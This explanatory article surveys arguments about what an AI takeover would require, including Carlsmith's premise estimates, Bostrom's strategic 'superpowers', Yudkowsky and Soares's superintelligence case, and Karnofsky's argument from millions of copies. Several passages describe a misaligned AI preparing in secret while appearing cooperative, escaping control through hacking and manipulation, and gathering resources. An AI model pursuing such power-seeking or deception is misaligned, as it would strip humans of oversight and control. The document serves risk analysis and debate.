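# What an AI system would need to take over the world

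## What counts as an AI takeover and how its requirements are worked out

An AI takeover is an event or process in which artificial intelligence systems actively seize enough power that humans can no longer decide the course of civilisation or regain that ability. None has happened. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters study the possibility because companies are building AI systems that plan, use tools and act for long stretches without supervision, and because no known method guarantees that such systems will pursue only the goals their developers intend. Researchers call a system that pursues other goals misaligned. People who agree about the likelihood of misalignment often disagree sharply about what a misaligned system would need to take over, including which abilities and resources, and how much help from people or other AIs.

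Humans lose control of AI systems when they can no longer reliably steer or stop them. This loss of control is active if the systems resist, and passive if people have handed over decisions they cannot take back. Only the active kind counts as a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, makes the same distinction and adds that experts do not agree on which combination of capabilities active loss of control would require.

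### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Talk of AI "destroying humanity" runs together outcomes that differ in who is left alive and what they can still do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three of them. Extinction is the death of every human being. In an irreversible collapse of civilisation people survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable human future. In permanent disempowerment people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost all meaningful influence over the long-term future, along with any realistic way of getting it back. The umbrella term is existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future potential. (Whether a takeover must by definition be a catastrophe is a matter of dispute, since it depends partly on what the AIs would do with the world afterwards.)

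Disruption, irreversible collapse and extinction need separate arguments, because evidence for one is mostly not evidence for another. Proof that an AI could knock out electricity and communications across several continents would establish a terrible disruption. To establish irreversible collapse, one would also have to explain why the survivors could never rebuild. A failure to recover within fifty years would not be enough, because recovery could take longer. People live scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecks global institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill everyone.

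An AI system may be able to disempower people without causing any of this damage. The relevant evidence is whether institutions still let people challenge a decision, replace a system or change the goals it serves. Evidence that humans would survive an AI takeover therefore doesn't show whether they would have any say afterwards.

The distinction between takeover and extinction matters because writers who take the first very seriously can doubt the second. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts in its subtitle that large fractions of people will die but that "literal human extinction seems unlikely". The notes are, by their own description, speculative and low-effort, so the prediction deserves little weight as a forecast, but it does show that the two beliefs are consistent.

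### Ruling the world and wrecking it

The standard term for the lead an AI would need is "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The size of that lead depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*. The entry also suggests that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler has to be safe from present and future attacks.

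That last point is largely why Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, added a second, lower threshold called a major strategic advantage. This is a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where "catastrophic" means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An AI could meet this threshold with no prospect of ruling afterwards. For instance, it might do enormous harm and then lose, or destroy the infrastructure it runs on.

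Sotala argues that an AI with rivals may have reason to act before it is confident of winning. If two AI systems could each reach a decisive advantage given enough time to prepare, then the longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In one of his scenarios, many weak, misaligned systems turn against humanity early for this reason, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. He adds that such a catastrophe could weaken institutions and long-term planning, making a later and worse failure more likely.

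The lower threshold also changes which abilities count. Bostrom's argument relies on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sotala observes that a superintelligence is worrying because it would have whatever abilities a takeover requires, so an AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities and concedes that he has no complete list. How good an AI would have to be at any of them depends on how good the defences are. In some positions it would need no unusual ability, since a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

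### Why an AI might seek power at all

The usual reason for expecting an AI to have a motive to seize power is instrumental convergence, the argument that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would still be useful to it, for hiring research assistants or paying for computers. The review also reports several objections. One is that some of the supposedly universal subgoals may not be universal. Self-improvement, for example, is risky for an AI that cannot be sure its improved successor will keep its goals. Another is that the argument should consider the goals future systems actually acquire, which training will constrain, rather than all possible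 goals. Whether an AI would have a motive to seize power is a separate question from whether it would be able to, since it may have either the motive or the means without the other.

### From intelligence to power

Sienicki and Sienicki make the most explicit recent attempt to break down the abilities an AI would need for a takeover. They use five dimensions to describe an AI system that acts on its own account.

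Capability is what the system can do in a particular domain. A narrow skill can matter a great deal if the system uses it through a powerful interface, while a high score on a reasoning test does not establish that the system can carry out a long plan. Autonomy is the extent to which the system chooses and executes steps without human approval. This freedom is separate from the skill with which the system uses it, since operators may give broad permissions to an unskilled system or closely supervise a highly skilled one. Access covers the channels through which the system can affect anything, including software tools, communications, an organisation's workflow and people who act on its advice. The same model presents different risks in a sealed test environment and in a company's operations.

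Persistence is how long the activity continues. It can come from memory, scheduled tasks or institutions' dependence on the system, and it doesn't require an urge to survive. Strategic competence is the ability to anticipate how others will respond, reallocate resources and change plans after a setback. It matters most when humans resist, as they presumably would in a takeover.

These five are not meant as a checklist. A single brief action could have lasting consequences without any persistence, and a malicious user could do great harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy. But a takeover in the strict sense seems hard to achieve without most of the five, because it has to last and overcome opponents who adapt.

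Intelligence is also distinct from the resources, authority and coordination that turn it into power. Resources include computation, money, data, tools and human assistance. Authority is the set of decisions that a person or organisation lets the system make, which may be smaller than the set its technical access makes possible. Coordination is how the system's actions combine with those of other systems, institutions and people. Actions can combine without a common plan, for example when copies of one model make the same error everywhere at once. Anyone who argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI would take over therefore needs to explain how it would get resources, authority and coordination, or why it could manage without them.

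Sienicki and Sienicki put the autonomous route into a formula:

$$\rho_{\text{auto}} = f(C, A, X, P, S, M, W)$$

The first five letters stand for capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, $M$ for the degree of misalignment, and $W$ for the weakness of the safeguards. The formula is less informative than it looks, because the paper does not specify $f$ and has no scale for measuring any of the inputs. The paper describes its formulas as conceptual and uncalibrated, and cautions that $\rho_{\text{auto}}$ is not a probability. It also avoids multiplying the factors together, because a single zero would then make the whole product zero, which would imply that every factor is indispensable.

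One of their equations does hold exactly, though only as bookkeeping. The probability of an existential outcome equals

P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe),

where Q is the chance that humanity, once a civilisation-scale catastrophe has struck, still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The last term is easy to forget. It covers cases such as a gradual loss of influence with no disaster at any point.

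### Multiplying steps and adding routes

An analyst who wants to turn a list of requirements into a probability has to decide how they combine. A conjunctive estimate treats several conditions as all necessary, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities and each added condition lowers the result. A disjunctive estimate assumes that any one of several routes is enough, so adding routes raises the result.

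The best-known conjunctive estimate comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It divides the risk into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

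| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that plans and understands power becomes feasible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 25% |
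| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | about 5% | about 0.2% |

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Even in 2021 his estimate was tentative, with optimistic and pessimistic inputs giving results from roughly 1% to 40%.

The table still shows where the forecasts differ. The superforecasters were *more* worried than Carlsmith that dangerous systems would arrive and be hard to make safe, but less worried about what would follow. By far the widest gap, a factor of eight, is on the fifth premise, that misaligned systems already doing great damage could go on to disempower everyone, which is the premise about what a takeover requires. Carlsmith moved only "somewhat" towards their numbers, because their written arguments had not persuaded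 him and their record on questions this distant is less proven.

Carlsmith's six probabilities can be multiplied without assuming that the premises are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. But the product can still be too low, for psychological reasons that Carlsmith himself lists. People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are. They also hesitate to give very high probabilities, so adding premises lowers the total. The superforecasters' answers show a similar pattern. Asked directly for the probability of the whole scenario, they said 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. The product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith thought this added a percentage point or two.

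Some critics think this approach is backwards. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that survival requires many things to go right at once, including technical solutions, well-run AI teams and global coordination. He considers ruin the default and puts its probability above 90%. Eli Lifland makes a milder criticism in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He says that asking how a catastrophe might happen, rather than how the world might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, may bias everyone towards low probability estimates.

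The reply in *AI doom is not only disjunctive* seems right insofar as we can't tell how likely an outcome is just from whether it needs all of several conditions or only one of them. An event that needs ten independent conditions, each 99% likely, still has about a 90% chance of happening. Soares's conclusion depends on how unlikely his conditions for survival are, just as Carlsmith's depends on his six percentages.

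Nor does anyone have to choose one form. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies along each of two paths to extinction or permanent disempowerment and then adds the paths. With the steps that the paths share taken out in front, the sum is

$$P_{\text{doom}} = p_1 p_2 \times \left[\, p_3 + (1 - p_3) \times p_4 \,\right]$$

$p_1$ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and $p_2$ is the chance that it then takes over. $p_3$ and $p_4$ are the probabilities for the two ways in which the AI in charge could fail to be both well aligned and open to correction. The factor $(1 - p_3)$ keeps the formula from counting any case twice. Both paths include $p_1 p_2$, so anything that makes a takeover less likely lowers the probability of both.

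### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a takeover by a certain route has four requirements: the AI must be capable enough, it must get enough resources, nobody must stop it in time, and it must be able to keep what it has taken. Suppose also that each has a 50% chance of being met, a figure made up for illustration.

If the four are independent, the route succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. With three independent routes of this kind, the chance that all three fail is 0.9375 cubed, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%.

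This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the requirements are independent, which is rarely plausible. An AI capable enough to plan a takeover is probably also better than average at acquiring resources and evading those who would stop it. If each requirement is still 50% likely on its own, but each later one becomes 80% likely once those before it are met, the probability of the single route rises to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 26%. If the four requirements are always met or missed together, it rises to 50%.

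Correlation between *routes*, by contrast, lowers the combined probability. If all three routes depend on the same two requirements and differ in the other two, it drops from 18% to about 14%. If they share all four requirements, it is the same as for a single route.

| Assumption | One route | Three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything independent | 6% | 18% |
| Routes share two of their four requirements | 6% | 14% |
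| Routes succeed or fail together | 6% | 6% |
| Steps linked (80% once earlier ones hold), routes independent | 26% | 59% |
| Steps succeed or fail together, routes independent | 50% | 88% |

Meeting one requirement can also lower the odds of meeting the next. For example, if gathering resources makes an AI easier to notice, a route's true probability of success is below 6%.

The same arithmetic applies to defence. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together once in ten cases, as often as a single safeguard would. So anyone who argues that a takeover is nearly impossible because many things would have to go wrong needs to show that they would not all go wrong for the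 same reason.

### Three views

There are three main views on what would be enough for an AI takeover. The first is that superhuman intelligence would suffice, because an AI far better than people at planning, science and persuasion could get whatever else it needed. The second is that large numbers of human-level AIs, which can do roughly what a skilled person can across most cognitive work, would suffice if they acted together. Bales and colleagues call the first route supercapability and the second supernumerosity. The third view is that physical and human obstacles make a takeover very hard even for very capable systems. Its defenders include researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who have set out four requirements that an AI would have to meet to cause extinction.

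## The view that superhuman intelligence would be enough

The first view is that an AI far more intelligent than people could start without money, machines or allies and then acquire them. The standard statement is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restated the view in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an essay on artificial general intelligence. He and Nate Soares then argued for it in a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

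### The human precedent

The argument starts from what intelligence did for humans. In a short essay called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributes human dominance to ingenuity rather than strong muscles or sharp teeth. He adds that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. In his later book of the same name, he argues that humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas themselves.

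*Superintelligence 8* (2014), an online reading group's guide to one chapter of the book *Superintelligence*, quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He argues that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable power. Davis suggests that a superintelligence might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, with a much larger brain but hardly more control over what happens to the planet.

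Members of the reading group also pointed out that human power has grown enormously over the past 20,000 years while human brains have stayed much the same, so most of the growth must have come from people storing knowledge and passing it on. This weakens the precedent as proof that raw intelligence brings power, but it isn't very reassuring about AI. A system that has learned from the written record starts with much of that knowledge, and it may be better than people at storing and sharing what it learns next.

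### From better thinking to control of resources

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by denying that machine ability will stop at the human level. In *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI publishes in a revised version, Yudkowsky's evidence is AlphaZero, a program that overtook all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after a day or so of playing against itself. (Go is a friendly case, since the rules never change and a practice game costs almost nothing.)

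MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes superintelligence as, at minimum, like a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. The speed figure comes from comparing hardware. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares allow a thousand transistor operations in a row for each firing of a neuron, which still leaves a factor of ten thousand. They present the calculation as an illustration of what physics permits, so it doesn't show how fast a particular AI system would do research.

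Speed matters to the argument because technology decides wars. A modern army would beat an eleventh-century one, and an AI that thought ten thousand times faster than a human would do about two hundred years of thinking in a week. Yudkowsky and Soares think that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions could be enough, and they cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from their opponents'. But smallpox and many local allies also helped the conquistadors, so their success is poor evidence for what a technological lead can do by itself.

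Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently powerful mind could turn any reasonably wide channel of influence into overwhelming capability that no longer depends on human infrastructure. If so, an AI would need little to start with. A channel is anything through which the system's output changes something outside it, such as an internet connection or a person who reads the system's answers and acts on them. Advice that works earns trust and further requests for advice, and money earned online pays for computing power and people's labour. On this account, the AI can then work towards technology of its own.

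Nobody doubts that such channels exist. Developers could bury an AI underground with no network or human contact, but MIRI points out that it would then be useless, and companies build AI to affect the world. The argument is weaker on how an AI would turn influence into control. Read literally, the claim that a *sufficiently* powerful mind would find this easy is close to true by definition, because a mind that found it hard would not count as sufficiently powerful. Yudkowsky makes the claim more concrete with the example of a hypothetical technology for manufacturing at the scale of molecules. He thinks existing analysis shows that physics allows enough of this technology to make his point. The argument then relies on an AI being able to develop something like it quickly, with little help and without anyone stopping it.

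Yudkowsky also argues that humans would get only one attempt, because engineers could not learn from a failure that killed everyone. According to MIRI, a superintelligent opponent would also give no warning. It would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could win, and it could prepare several approaches at once, only one of which would have to work.

### Bostrom's six strategic skills

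Bostrom breaks "intelligence" down into six skills, which he calls superpowers, that would matter most to an AI trying to take over the world.

| Skill | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering people's decisions, escaping human control |
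| Hacking | Taking over hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for everything else |

An AI need not start with all six skills, because one may let it acquire the others. For example, a system that is very good at AI research but socially inept could use its research ability to give itself social skills. Bostrom's outline of a takeover follows this order. Researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself, until it does most of that work and acquires whatever skills it lacked. It then prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and finally acts openly.

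Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that hacks better than any human hacker doesn't qualify if the world's security teams, with their own software, can jointly keep up with it. A system with several superpowers by this definition could quite plausibly take over. But it is uncertain whether any system would get that far ahead of everyone else combined, and we can't tell from the list of skills.

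In the same chapter, Bostrom considers a second threshold, the abilities an agent would need to take over much of the reachable universe if it were patient, careful about existential risks, internally united and unopposed. He thinks human-level intelligence would be enough, which would make other agents the main obstacle for an agent with ordinary intelligence.

Other agents can also stop an AI from using one skill to gain the others. A member of the reading group imagined an AI so good at trading shares that it gathered a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would permanently shut the stock markets before it let one trader become so dominant. An AI's economic success lasts only as long as other people honour its property and contracts. Improving its own code is the safest way for an AI to gain new skills, since it may need no cooperation from others beyond access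 to computers.

### Sudden and gradual rises in ability

Whether one AI could get ahead of everyone else combined depends heavily on how quickly ability rises. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes three ways in which it could jump:

- **Hardware overhang.** Computers are already powerful enough to run a great many fast AIs, and then someone finds the algorithm that makes use of them.
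- **Speed explosion.** AIs design faster hardware, run on it, and so design the next generation sooner. Somebody still has to manufacture the chips, so a rapid explosion requires automated factories as well.
- **Intelligence explosion.** An AI creates a smarter AI, which creates one that is smarter still.

Any of these can trigger or speed up the others. If one system went from human level to superintelligence within days, its rivals would still be near human level, and nobody would have had time to react.

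Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, connects the expectation of such a jump to an older picture of AI. Yudkowsky and others were at first sceptical of deep learning and thought explicit programming more promising. An explicitly written program would not need lengthy training, so it might improve itself in hours or weeks. Pimpale expects successors to today's language models to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, with several projects advancing together and none far ahead.

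Against this, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine" on which even a small lead becomes insurmountable. Once AI does most of the work of AI research, its holders reason, the better system also improves faster, so the gap can only widen. (A rival "replacement doctrine" expects AI to take over much of people's work without giving anyone the military means to prevail over everyone else.)

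The dominance doctrine depends on fast progress and on a lead that lasts. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead and ability, on some imaginary scale, doubles every year for everybody. The leader's system is then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles every month instead, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable, even with no sudden jump. But if copying, theft and imitation also speed up and shorten the lead to two weeks, the ratio drops back to about 1.4.

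*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019) argues against the common view that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth spread over many projects, trade and theft sharing out the gains, and coalitions forming against the leader. A few months later, its author realised that one of the key arguments was "importantly flawed", according to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, and offered an improved version. So gradual progress does not rule out a decisive lead, but the case for one is much less secure without a sudden jump in capability.

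AI could also be dangerous if it progressed gradually. Sotala also describes a scenario in which businesses hand more and more work to AI because it is cheaper, until AI systems run large parts of society. One of those systems could still make a sudden leap in capability later, from a much stronger starting position.

### What faster thinking cannot speed up

The most common objection to the argument is that thought is only one input to technology. Somebody also has to run experiments, build equipment and wait for results. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. If two hours of a three-hour shopping trip are spent on horseback, a car ten times faster cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

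The same reasoning gives a general formula. If a fraction $w$ of a research project consists of waiting for the physical world, and an AI does everything else $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/k}$$

When $k$ is 10,000, the speed-up is about 10 if a tenth of the project is spent waiting, and about 99 if a hundredth is. MIRI's two hundred years of progress a week would require almost no waiting, and *The Problem* acknowledges that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster just because thinking did.

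Yudkowsky and Soares reply that $w$ is not fixed, because clever people find ways to wait less. They may find the answer in earlier observations, use a simulation, run many rough tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever of several theories is true. Software engineers can try something and fix it, but designers of space probes can't risk many failures, so they plan for years and pack as many experiments as possible into each launch. A mind that thinks fast enough would treat every experiment this way, because each one would take so long relative to its thinking.

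Their historical examples give weaker support. Astronomers first tested Einstein's general relativity on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, more than three years after he published it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could have accepted the theory sooner, because it already explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. That is fair, but they chose the example knowing that the theory had passed the test. They also cite the Human Genome Project, in which intelligent people attacked a bottleneck and improved their methods as they went. The project finished two years early, but it still took thirteen years.

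How far $w$ can fall probably depends on the subject. It may get close to zero where the laws are known and computers can simulate them, but it is harder to reduce where the subject is other people, as it would be for much of any takeover plan. An AI cannot rehearse a conflict with the real governments and companies it would face, and a visible failure would alert them. Yudkowsky's point about having only one attempt therefore applies to the AI too, unless it can hide its failures.

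Energy and industry impose another kind of delay. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* argues that the enormous computing clusters in some forecasts of superintelligence would take a long time to build, because expanding production of one advanced product requires expanding production of all its components, and everything that people have to do or approve is slow. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million just planning its next collider. This objection is strong against any route to power that requires a lot of new construction, but weaker against an AI that works through existing companies, computers and people.

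Even the slower figures would be alarming. Pimpale thinks the first dangerous technologies from a superintelligence would be ones people already expect within twenty to fifty years. A tenfold speed-up would bring them within two to five years, and a hundredfold one within about ten weeks to six months. Other people could at least notice and respond over several years, but they might not over ten weeks, so $w$ matters a great deal even if no value of it makes superintelligence safe.

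### Concrete mechanisms and the chess answer

Critics have long asked exactly what the AI would do, and MIRI has asked too. Its *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014) invited readers to suggest how an AI on an internet-connected computer might gain control of substantial physical resources, preferably using technology that normal scientists expected within fifteen years. One commenter replied that this was a request for horror stories, and that analysis would have to begin with pages of assumptions about the available technology, the AI's computing needs and its motives.

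Another commenter parodied the genre with an AI of 1920 that takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone better than any human clerk can. Stories of this type often credit the AI with an advantage that comes from the technology of its period, which its opponents would share. A modern spreadsheet would have been astonishing in 1920, but by the time anybody could build one, many other people had one too.

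Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody needs to know how a superintelligence would win to predict that it would. A person playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves, since that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. They defend this reasoning in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. The rules of chess fix the consequences of every move, but no player can see them all, and a stronger player sees more. A surprising move from a stronger player is therefore evidence that the weaker player has missed something. MIRI adds that the weaker side is worse off in reality than in chess, because reality allows many more kinds of move and nobody can prepare for all of them.

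The reasoning is sound only if the two sides begin on roughly equal terms. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* shows this with AlphaZero, which also plays chess. AlphaZero's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, is around 3500, and a typical grandmaster's is about 2500. At an estimated 200 points per pawn, playing without its queen would lower AlphaZero's effective rating by some 2000 points, to about 1500, so the grandmaster should win easily. The estimate is rough, since nobody has shown that a pawn is worth the same number of points across such a wide range of ratings, but there is clearly *some* handicap that skill cannot overcome.

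An AI would start a takeover at a large disadvantage, because people own the buildings, the power supply and the weapons, and can make laws against it. It might gain some of these resources by persuading people, earning money or stealing, so the argument depends heavily on the step from a channel to resources. MIRI's point about the variety of moves in real life also counts partly against the view. A better chess player can calculate reliably because the game has no hidden information or chance, but an AI in the real world would have to act on incomplete information about its opponents.

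Predicting the winner also requires knowing how much stronger one side is. People are sure about Stockfish because it has beaten strong players in a great many games, but there is no such record for a contest between an AI and humanity. Lawfare's review of the book lists three open questions that Yudkowsky and Soares "do not—and perhaps cannot—conclusively settle", including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* collects critiques of the book, including the essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

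Defenders of the view also treat ability as a separate premise. For example, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* lists "High Early Capabilities" separately from its assumptions about what AI systems would want.

### Questions for testing a pathway

Pimpale proposes making the claim easier to test by asking the same questions about each possible pathway. The questions concern a person, company or state that uses an AI, but most also apply to an AI that acts for itself.

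| Pimpale's question | What it becomes for an AI acting for itself |
|---|---|
| How plausible is the pathway, all things considered? | The same |
| How ready is the technology? | Would the AI have to invent something first, and test it? |
| Which actors could use it? | Does it require a state's authority, or could an AI without any legal standing do it? |
| What material precursors does it need? | Could the AI get them without owning anything at the start? |
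| How long would the actor need control of the AI? | How long would the AI have to go unnoticed or unstopped? |
| What are the potential counters? | The same |

Pimpale also defines the goal more precisely, saying that an actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so. The condition about willingness reflects the early Cold War, when only the United States had usable atomic weapons. Some senior officers favoured a preventive war, and President Eisenhower recoiled at the number of deaths. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* likewise calls superintelligence a decisive advantage "in the same sense as nukes", but the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world. A misaligned AI might lack such scruples, though its opponents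 might still be able to retaliate against the data centres and power plants it ran on.

These questions can still be useful when the technology is unknown. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a scientist in 1850 could not have guessed many of the next century's inventions, but that scientists have predicted some inventions decades or centuries ahead. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some thirty years before anyone built one, without knowing how they would work. Pimpale expects early superintelligence to reach the easier, already imagined technologies first. An actor with a good chance of winning would also have reason to take the first workable route rather than wait for an exotic one while its rivals caught up.

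There is a tradeoff between how ready a technology is and how hard it is to counter. A pathway that uses familiar technology needs little invention, but defenders know about it and can prepare. A completely new technology might surprise everyone, but the AI would first have to develop and test it, which takes time and materials and gives people more chances to notice. Superintelligence would ease both problems, but it isn't clear that it would remove either. MIRI responds that the AI could try many approaches at once, though that helps much less if all of them depend on the AI staying hidden.

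## The view that many human-level AIs would be enough

The second view is that AIs could take over through numbers, without superior intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave its best-known statement in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that AIs no more capable than people could defeat all of humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so quietly influencing people would not count.

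Karnofsky assumes that people, for some strange reason, keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them, and asks whether the AIs would win. He compares these AIs to a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are, who want to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Such a population would be alarming, but the comparison leaves out that it would own its planet, while AIs run on computers that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky spends much of his argument trying to deal with this difference.

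The advantage of the argument is that it avoids the dispute about what superintelligence could do. As Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *#158*, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the whole case for extreme concern survives even if no AI is ever smarter than the most capable humans, because developers can copy an AI and can't copy a person. (This sets a rather high bar for "human-level", since very few people are top scientists, let alone top scientists, engineers and traders at once.)

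### How many copies could run

Training a new AI takes an enormous amount of computation, and running it afterwards takes far less. A developer with enough computing power to train a human-level AI could therefore use the same machines to run a great many copies. Engineers count the work in FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic. If training takes $C$ FLOP and one copy uses $r$ FLOP per second, the same amount of computation is enough to run

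$$N = \frac{C}{r \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}}$$

copies for a year each, because a year has about 31.5 million seconds.

Karnofsky adapted his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the world. He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, take $10^{30}$ FLOP to train and use $10^{14}$ FLOP per second to run. At that rate, the computation used for training could run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. So whoever trained the first human-level AI could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

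The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long training took. The developer's machines could run 300 million copies if they took a year to train the AI, or about 1.2 billion if they took only three months.

Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate for that input alone would reduce his figure from 300 million copies to 30 million. But he says that the report's central assumptions taken together, which put the AI's arrival later, would give even more copies than his own.

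Nobody in 2022 could check these inputs against a working system of the relevant kind. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, starts from actual hardware and estimates that OpenAI had about $10^{25}$ FLOP a day for running its models. At that rate, Karnofsky's $10^{30}$ FLOP would last about 270 years. GPT-5, then the company's leading model, needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce each token, the fragment of a word that language models read and write.

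The number of tokens equal to a day of human work is much harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person one hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. The table below keeps the computing power fixed at $10^{25}$ FLOP a day and changes only the computation needed for one person's workday.

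| Basis for the cost | FLOP per workday | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed, cheapest tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 420 million |
| METR tasks, fewest and cheapest tokens | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 125 million |
| Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for eight hours | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 million |
| METR tasks, most and dearest tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2 million |
| A human brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for eight hours | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 350,000 |

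The largest answer is about 1,200 times the smallest, purely because of the cost per copy. Epoch AI's own estimate combines the two ways of counting tokens with statistics on how much people use the model, and comes out at 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. It puts the brain-based figure at only 100,000, because it assumes that each simulated brain runs day and night and counts as one worker. (It calls this 500 times smaller than its main estimate, but its own numbers imply about 70 times.)

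These AIs match 7 million people only on the tasks that GPT-5 could do. They are not human-level, because there were many tasks that GPT-5 could not do with any amount of computation. Karnofsky's argument requires an AI that can do nearly all remote work at a low cost per copy, and an AI that capable might well think for longer about each task.

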